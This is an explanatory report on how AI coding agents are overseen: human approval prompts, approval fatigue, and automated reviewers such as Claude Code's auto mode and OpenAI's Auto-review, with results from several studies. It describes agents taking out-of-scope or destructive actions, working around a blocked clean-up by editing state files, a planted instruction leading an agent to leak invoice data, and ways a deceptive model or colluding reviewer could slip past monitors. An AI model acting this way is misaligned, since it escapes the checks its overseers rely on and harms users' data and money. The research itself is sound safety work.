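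A plain-language explanation of the command would help, but if the agent writes it, it can contain the same mistake as the command. Zhong and colleagues propose running the command first, in a file system that holds back all changes. The user then reviews the changed files and decides whether to keep the changes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. The researchers built both the system and the tests, so the system's performance on other people's projects is still unknown.

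Holding changes back works only for changes to files. Once an agent has read a password or sent an email, or a refund in the shop has reached the customer, nobody can undo it. Those actions still need a decision beforehand.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the most direct measurement of these decisions in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

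Anthropic reports the totals and the cases in which only one of the two blocked the command. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% interval about 12% to 16%), and the reviewer blocked 89%. Requiring both to approve would have added only six refusals to the reviewer's 937. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, which is below their average, so the commands that were hard for the model may have been hard for people too.

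The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking quickly from the start.

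The 13.6% may not hold for every engineer. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas the shop's engineer would have to explain a lost database to customers. Some testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the study could be dangerous. Anthropic was testing its own product, and "clearly dangerous" was its own description of the commands. It published the result in an article announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default. The article doesn't give the false-positive rates for this experiment.

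Still, people would have to do more than six times as well on their own projects to match the reviewer. Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These users did have something at stake, but they had chosen their own mode. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so the comparison is distorted if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

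### Approval rates and blanket rules

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate is a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, but the rate alone doesn't measure how many dangerous requests they approve.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule has nearly the same effect as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five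 weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Users tend to write these rules for commands they consider routine, so the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, yet users still approve 97% of them. The rules also mean that a company can't assume it has human checkpoints just because its agent came with them. In the shop, the engineer could switch off approval for deploys on a busy afternoon, unless the owners control that setting.

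### How developers describe their own care

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant clicking cancels out the time an agent is supposed to save. The gap between this 47.7% and the experiment's 13.6% could mean that people overrate their own care, or that careful reading often isn't enough to recognise a dangerous command. The two studies involved different people, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

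About three quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% would never grant full administrator rights. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things. This is sensible for most files but risky as a general habit, because an agent that has read a password can pass it on. Most respondents seemed aware of this risk, as 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

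Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

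Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Frequent users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long developers had used agents. Developers who worried more about risks were no more likely to use safeguards, though they were somewhat more likely to remove sensitive details from what they typed.

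The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the other respondents for six of the seven types of action. This is probably the most worrying result in the survey, although it doesn't show that working on these systems makes people careless. The answers are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as careless, duplicate or otherwise unusable.

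Developers who inspected diffs, which show old and new code side by side, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Their respondents also intervened more often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). A prompt that shows only the next command is little help with misunderstandings.

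### Plain descriptions and standing rules

The requests in these studies were mostly technical. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry with requests in everyday language. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

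Participants who had to answer every request approved 40% of the seven unrequested actions, a much better result than in Anthropic's experiment. The plain language, the short session and the high share of bad requests may each have helped, but the design can't separate their effects. Approval rates ranged from 21% for announcing the user's trip in public to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have liked the idea of the call, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake.

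A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They mostly put the decision off, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Overall, this group blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group without rules.

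It isn't clear why the rules made things worse. Participants who set a rule may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. Recruitment could also explain part of the difference, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited only for the group with rules. Participants felt about equally in control with and without rules, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a checkpoint works.

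### Showing cumulative consequences

Some requests are impossible to judge one at a time, however clear the wording. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

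Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, gave each interface to 20 of them, and had everyone decide on six unsafe and six legitimate requests. That made 960 decisions:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
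| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restrictions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface shows the user's restriction verbatim, followed by a plain description of the steps' combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give those rows to the auditor. Each statement links to the logged steps behind it. The interface does not label the request a violation, which leaves the decision to the person.

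Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points across the first three interfaces, and by another 8.3 with the better arrangement. The effect of the arrangement is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 points in its favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence that the new arrangement saved time is slightly stronger.

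Better information also raised the share of legitimate requests that people refused, from about 8% with the short description to 14% with the last interface. The volunteers knew nothing about the work behind the requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, which may have made them more suspicious than an engineer would be. In real use, unsafe requests are rare, and Hossain and colleagues expect approving requests out of habit to become the main risk.

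Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30, as many as with the plain log. A single sentence may be too short to convey how information passed through several files.

The experiment also assumed that the stated consequences were correct. In practice, software has to work out the consequences by tracking which file came from which. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, flagged six more as uncertain and missed seven. When some of the agent's steps were missing from the record, it detected only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. A clear but mistaken summary might be worse than none, and nobody has tested whether people notice when the summary is wrong.

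### Complacency

Psychologists documented this kind of inattention long before AI agents existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected them very well under either system.

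Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and came to similar conclusions. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

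An engineer who answers approval prompts while writing other code is in much the same position as the people in the flight simulator, because both are monitoring a system that is nearly always right while doing something else. The comparison isn't perfect, since a prompt stops the agent and requires an answer, while the people in the simulator had to notice a failure unprompted. But if it holds, improving the agent will make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. Adding a second approver would still leave most dangerous commands undetected. Two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of them would together catch 25%, and two colleagues who both trust the agent would probably catch fewer, because they are likely to miss the same ones.

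The result for people with a single task suggests a better remedy. The shop's agent could collect its refund requests during the day, and the engineer could review them in one sitting while doing nothing else. The owners could also add an occasional fake request that the engineer should refuse. This would measure the engineer's attention and might help maintain it.

### Fewer prompts with more information

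If every prompt uses up some attention, a harness that asks about trivial actions weakens the check on serious ones:

share of dangerous actions stopped = s · c(n)

Here s is the share of dangerous actions that lead to a prompt, and c(n) is the share of those actions that the person refuses after n earlier prompts. If the agent asks about everything in a long session, s is 1 but c falls to about 5%, by Anthropic's figures. An agent that asks rarely would keep c near 17%, so it would stop more dangerous actions if its prompts covered more than about 29% of them (5 divided by 17).

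This calculation assumes that the number of prompts causes the decline. Yan's results give reason to doubt this, since participants with standing rules answered fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18) but approved more of the unrequested actions. Even the best case, 17%, is poor, so the prompts also have to be better.

Better prompts take longer to read, so they are practical only if there are few of them. At Hossain and colleagues' median of 33.2 seconds, reviewing all 10,000 of the shop's monthly tool calls would take about 92 hours. Suppose the shop requires approval only for deploys and refunds, which come to 60 requests a month, one of them dangerous. The engineer would need about 33 minutes a month, compared with 16 for prompts with only a short description. If the engineer did as well as the volunteers, the better prompts would reduce the chance of approving the dangerous request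 from 55% to 24%, but the engineer would wrongly refuse three or four more requests a month. That seems worthwhile for deploys. It is less clear for refunds, because the payment provider's $50 cap already keeps each loss small.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union will soon legally require human oversight of AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

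The article does not require approval of every action. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's agent would probably fall outside both groups, while an agent that screens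 job applicants would be in the first. Adding a human checkpoint would not change that agent's classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in whether a system is high-risk.

Article 14 also names automation bias, and providers must enable awareness of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness is a modest goal, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias, and Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of incidents were no more careful. The requirement that oversight be effective could be more demanding. The article sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch, but a provider would struggle to call its oversight effective if its own tests showed reviewers approving most dangerous requests.

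## Automated reviewers in place of a person

If people approve most dangerous requests, a company may do better to have a model review the requests instead. Claude Code has offered such a reviewer, called auto mode, since March 2026 and now uses it by default in interactive sessions. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described it as a middle path between approving every step and skipping permission checks altogether. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. In the companies' own tests, the reviewers caught more than 80% of dangerous actions. Outside researchers, using harder cases, have seen them let most dangerous actions through.

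### How auto mode decides

Suppose the shop's agent runs in Claude Code while it works on the double charges. Each tool call goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the shop's own rules. A rule against a command blocks it at once, and a narrow permission, such as one for running the tests, lets it through. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
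2. Reading and searching files needs no review. Neither do edits inside the project folder, apart from certain protected files, because the engineer can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. Most other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. This is a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags a call, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
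5. If the second look confirms the block, the harness returns the denial to the agent with a reason, and tells it to find a safer route without working around the block.
6. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the engineer.

In both checks, the reviewer compares the call with a list of forbidden kinds of action, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The forbidden list includes live deploys by default, so the shop's agent could rewrite the payment code without review but would need the engineer's explicit request to release it. If the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the reviewer checks that assignment first, because the first agent's instruction would look like a request from the user inside the second agent's session.

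### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because the agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also removes tool outputs, where planted instructions enter a session. If planted text leads the agent to send data to an outside address, the reviewer can block the transfer without having read that text, because the user never asked for the transfer.

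In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool output made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to judge. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and tool output produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, a reviewer that can't see the output can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information from sources the agent doesn't control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether there is any and reports the result to the reviewer. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public.

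### Error rates of the two stages

Anthropic published these results in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | What the figure measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

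The second stage sees only the calls that the filter flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything new. The overall miss rate is

misses after both stages = m + (1 − m) · r

where m is the filter's miss rate and r is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage lets through. A rise from 6.6% to 17% implies an r of about 11%. The second stage also clears about 95% of the harmless calls that the filter flagged. For the shop, with 10,000 calls a month of which 20 are dangerous, it would prevent about 800 false blocks and let through about two more dangerous actions.

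This is a defensible tradeoff for a tool that people can switch off. OpenAI made a similar choice for a model that reviews code, accepting that it would find somewhat fewer faults in order to reduce false alarms, because users bypass a slow or noisy check. But the potential harm depends on what the two extra actions are. The shop could accept the tradeoff for changes that a backup can undo, but should not accept it for anything that affects customers' money.

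The 17% is also uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to spot.

### Consent read too broadly

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) has not agreed to overwriting the code's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but each rewording did more harm than good.

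The shop's engineer typed, "Find the cause and fix it." That covers a change to the payment code but not deleting the duplicate payments from the live database, though a generous reader might think it covers both.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the user must now name both the action they are allowing and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a branch's history, because the user must also say which branch. Consent covers one action unless the user says it is standing permission. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked whatever the user says. A user who wants one of these done has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

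An engineer can also prohibit actions in the conversation. If the engineer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks deploys until the engineer lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. The harness doesn't store the ban as a rule, so the reviewer has to find it by rereading the conversation. The ban can therefore disappear when the harness shortens a long session, as the instruction to the email agent did in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An important ban belongs in the settings, where the harness enforces it.

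### After a denial

A false block usually leads to one retry, because the agent reads the reason and finds another way. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions between mid-May and August included at least one denial.

Retries also give a misguided agent more chances. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that keeps trying has a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting one through before it reaches the limit of three consecutive blocks. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks a deletion will tend to block a reworded version of it.

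Returning a decision to a person also requires someone to be there. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. Under the current rules, if the run has no way to ask anyone, the harness blocks the action and the agent keeps working. This suits a long job that meets one harmless obstacle, but it removes the stop when nobody is watching. For overnight work, the shop would need its own automatic stop based on the number of denials.

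### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a design that relies more on the sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for permission only to cross its boundary, for example to reach the network or to write outside the permitted folders. A separate agent decides on these requests in the user's place. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

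Auto-review reads more than Anthropic's reviewer does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the agent's visible messages and tool output as well as the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. This helps it work out what a command will affect, but also makes its decision easier to influence through the agent's own account or planted text.

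A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The harness halts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections across three attack categories, and 90.2% when more categories were included, although OpenAI thought many of the additional misses were not serious. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that people would allow, but it is weak evidence that the approvals were right, because people approve nearly everything.

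Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare OpenAI's Auto-review with Claude's auto mode by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and none against three Claude models in auto mode. Without a reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, so Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked. Only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with permission checks off, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resist these attacks, but it barely tests auto mode. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

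### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closer to measuring how much damage remains. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

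How far the flagging distorts this comparison depends on three quantities:

share of flagged sessions with serious harm = h · d / F

The share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm is hd/F, where h is the share of all sessions with such harm, d is the share of those that the safety systems flag, and F is the share of all sessions that they flag. Even if auto mode prevented no harm, so that h and d were the same in both modes, this share would still be 2.4% in auto mode against 6.3% in the other mode if the systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often. That could happen if an attempt that the reviewer blocks is enough to get a session flagged.

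The figures could also be biased against the reviewer, because auto mode lets sessions run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm. Early users of auto mode may also have had safer projects or better backups. Publishing F for each mode would resolve part of this uncertainty. Randomly assigning the default mode to new users would resolve most of it, since each group would then contain the same mix of people and projects.

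### Requests that leave the scope open

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear aim but vague limits, such as to clean up stored files or cancel jobs. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded what the benchmark permitted.

Part of the problem was that the reviewer never saw 36.8% of the actions, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents achieved much the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the bad actions and blocked 31.9% of the good ones among the 160 it did see.

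In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests through the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions that its own agent proposed, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of any tool. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that.

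Yang and colleagues next added one sentence to each request that stated its scope, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False positives, original request | False positives, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

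The first column differs slightly from the earlier figures because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. Both kinds of error fell, which could not have happened if the reviewers had only become stricter. The sentence stating the scope helped the agents even more. When they repeated the tasks with it, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, though, and an engineer writing one in a hurry would leave gaps.

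By Anthropic's own standard, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. A reviewer that followed this standard would have blocked many of these actions and had the agent ask whose files it could delete, so an unstated rule doesn't fully explain the reviewers' mistakes.

Codex's reviewer had a different weakness, which was that it approved some actions even after rating them as poorly authorised by the user. With the scope stated, it gave that rating to 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible.

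### Approval based on effects

Even a precise request doesn't help if the command's text doesn't show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command before anyone approves it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, cuts off the network and executes the command. It then writes a short report of the files changed, any secrets read and any connections attempted. A second model compares this report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason for the block. The file system that Zhong and colleagues proposed also holds changes back, but it leaves the judgment to the agent and the user.

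The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first has 682 tasks in which an obvious way of meeting the request does harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a routine command runs a destructive tool. Each of these tasks is paired with a safe twin that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Reviewer | Tasks ending in harm, first benchmark | Tasks ending in harm, second benchmark | Safe twins blocked |
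|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Four other reviewers that judged only text did no better than auto mode on the first benchmark, with harm in 15.0% to 18.8% of tasks. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same harness, agent and reviewing model. The gap between them is modest on the first benchmark and very large on the second, where dangerous commands and their safe counterparts are worded identically.

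Making a text-only reviewer stricter doesn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues removed the report from Caper, its reviewer still prevented much of the harm in the second benchmark, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking the model to predict a command's effects from the files reduced harm to 3.9% but left false blocks at 61.8%; the model identified the right risks but couldn't confirm them.

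Observation also added little time or expense. The median review took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it, the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. With the report, a weaker reviewing model blocked 4.9% of the safe twins instead of 53.9%, but it did not prevent more harm.

Caper covers only shell commands whose effects the sandbox can contain. The shop could use it to rehearse a database change on a copy, but not a refund. A program may also behave differently the second time it runs. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to the check. The researchers built both Caper and the second benchmark, so an independent test could well find a smaller advantage.

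### Why the results differ

Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment and missed 81% of the out-of-scope actions in Ji and colleagues' test. Both can be true because the danger was in different places. A command that erases a database is dangerous on its face. Whether a command deletes the wrong person's files depends on a fact that the reviewer may not have, and what a build script does depends on code that the reviewer has not read. The overall miss rate is a weighted average:

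miss rate = v · m_visible + (1 − v) · m_hidden

where v is the share of dangerous actions that are recognisable from the request and the command. With miss rates of 11% and 81%, a shop where v is 90% would see the reviewer miss 18% of dangerous actions. If v were 50%, it would miss 46%.

Nobody has published v for real work, but ambiguous requests do occur there. Anthropic's incident log includes "clean up old branches" and "cancel my job", which are the same kind of request that Ji and colleagues used. More information also helped the reviewer in Anthropic's tests. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded sessions, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more facts about the environment.

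Some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The 14.8% in the Caper study is the share of all tasks, including those in which the agent never attempted anything harmful, that ended in harm, so it isn't directly comparable to a miss rate of 17%. The study is a good test of judging commands by their text, but it is a poorer test of the product Anthropic ships because it ran auto mode with an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer.

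For the shop, the easiest improvement is to add a sentence saying that the agent may change only the payment service and refund only the orders on the engineer's list. The next easiest is to run unfamiliar scripts on a copy first. The engineer should remain responsible for deploys, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A model judging a similar model

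In a paper on approval prompts published before auto mode was widespread, Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't replace the user in approving actions. An attack that fools the agent may also fool the reviewing model. The reviewing model judges actions against the user's request, which is often imprecise, and no model can recover a preference the user never expressed. Yang and colleagues' results strongly support the last two points. Wang and colleagues also note that none of the 21 systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That argument is weaker now that auto mode is the default, though auto mode still has fixed rules around it and a person to fall back on.

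The argument for a separate reviewer is that it has a different job from the main agent, even if both are the same kind of model. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers train the main agent to finish tasks, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. The Caper study offers some support. When the agent saw a summary of its own changes after each command and could undo them, 35.3% of the tasks in the second benchmark still ended in harm, over four times as many as when a separate model judged the changes first.

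A similar model may still share the agent's blind spots. What the shop needs to know is

harm = P(agent attempts it) · P(reviewer allows it, given that the agent attempted it)

The second factor can be much higher than the reviewer's average miss rate. The harmful actions an agent attempts are mostly ones it judges reasonable, and a reviewer built on a related model may judge them reasonable too. Testing the reviewer on obviously dangerous commands would not reveal this.

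The evidence so far suggests that similarity between the agent and its reviewer is not the main problem when mistakes are unintentional. Qwen Code used one model for both roles and missed 80% of out-of-scope actions, while Codex used two different OpenAI models and missed 93%. This comparison is loose because the two reviewers judged different actions. Yang and colleagues also had nine models judge the same 227 actions under the same procedure. Miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%, and the model that best separated good actions from bad ones still missed 29% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 30% of the good ones. Every model missed fewer bad actions when the scope was stated, so supplying the missing rule helped more reliably than changing the model.

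Stronger models did not fix the reviewers' misses. In OpenAI's own tests, more powerful models were better reviewers, but when Yang and colleagues gave Codex's reviewer a stronger model, its misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Switching Claude Code's reviewer to Claude Opus 5.5 reduced its misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness counts a refusal as a block. The switch also raised false blocks from 23 to 134 out of 224 harmless actions.

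None of these tests covers deliberate deception. A reviewer that reads only actions can stop a model with a hidden goal if the action breaks a rule, but not if the harmful action looks routine. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. If the reviewer shared the hidden goal, it might also approve actions it recognised as harmful. A reviewer from another developer would be less likely to share the goal, but the shop would then have to send that developer its code and its engineers' messages.

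## Rules that widen or narrow autonomy with the agent's record

A reviewer checks the shop agent's 300th refund the same way as its first. If hardly any refunds have needed correction, checking them all starts to look like a waste of time. Rules based on the agent's record are meant to solve this. The harness logs how the agent's actions turned out and gives it more autonomy after good results and less after bad ones.

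A report written after an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 supports this approach, which it calls graduated autonomy. The report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, advises developers to relax approval requirements only as an agent shows that it is reliable, partly as a response to approval fatigue. A company that follows this advice still has to decide which results count, how many are enough, who approves an increase in autonomy and how fast an agent should lose it. Three published designs make these choices very differently.

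### A level for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns how a particular professional works and has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. With this design, the shop's agent could run tests on its own while the engineer still checked all its refunds.

| Level | What the agent may do with the skill | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Watch people work, without producing anything | Guides its conclusions |
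| L0 | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Produce outputs meant for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2 | Carry out the skill alone, under monitoring | Steps in when something unusual happens |

The evidence for a promotion is how often a person had to correct the agent. The system divides a skill's outputs into windows of N consecutive outputs and calculates a correction rate for each window:

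ρ(W) = outputs in window W that a person corrected / N

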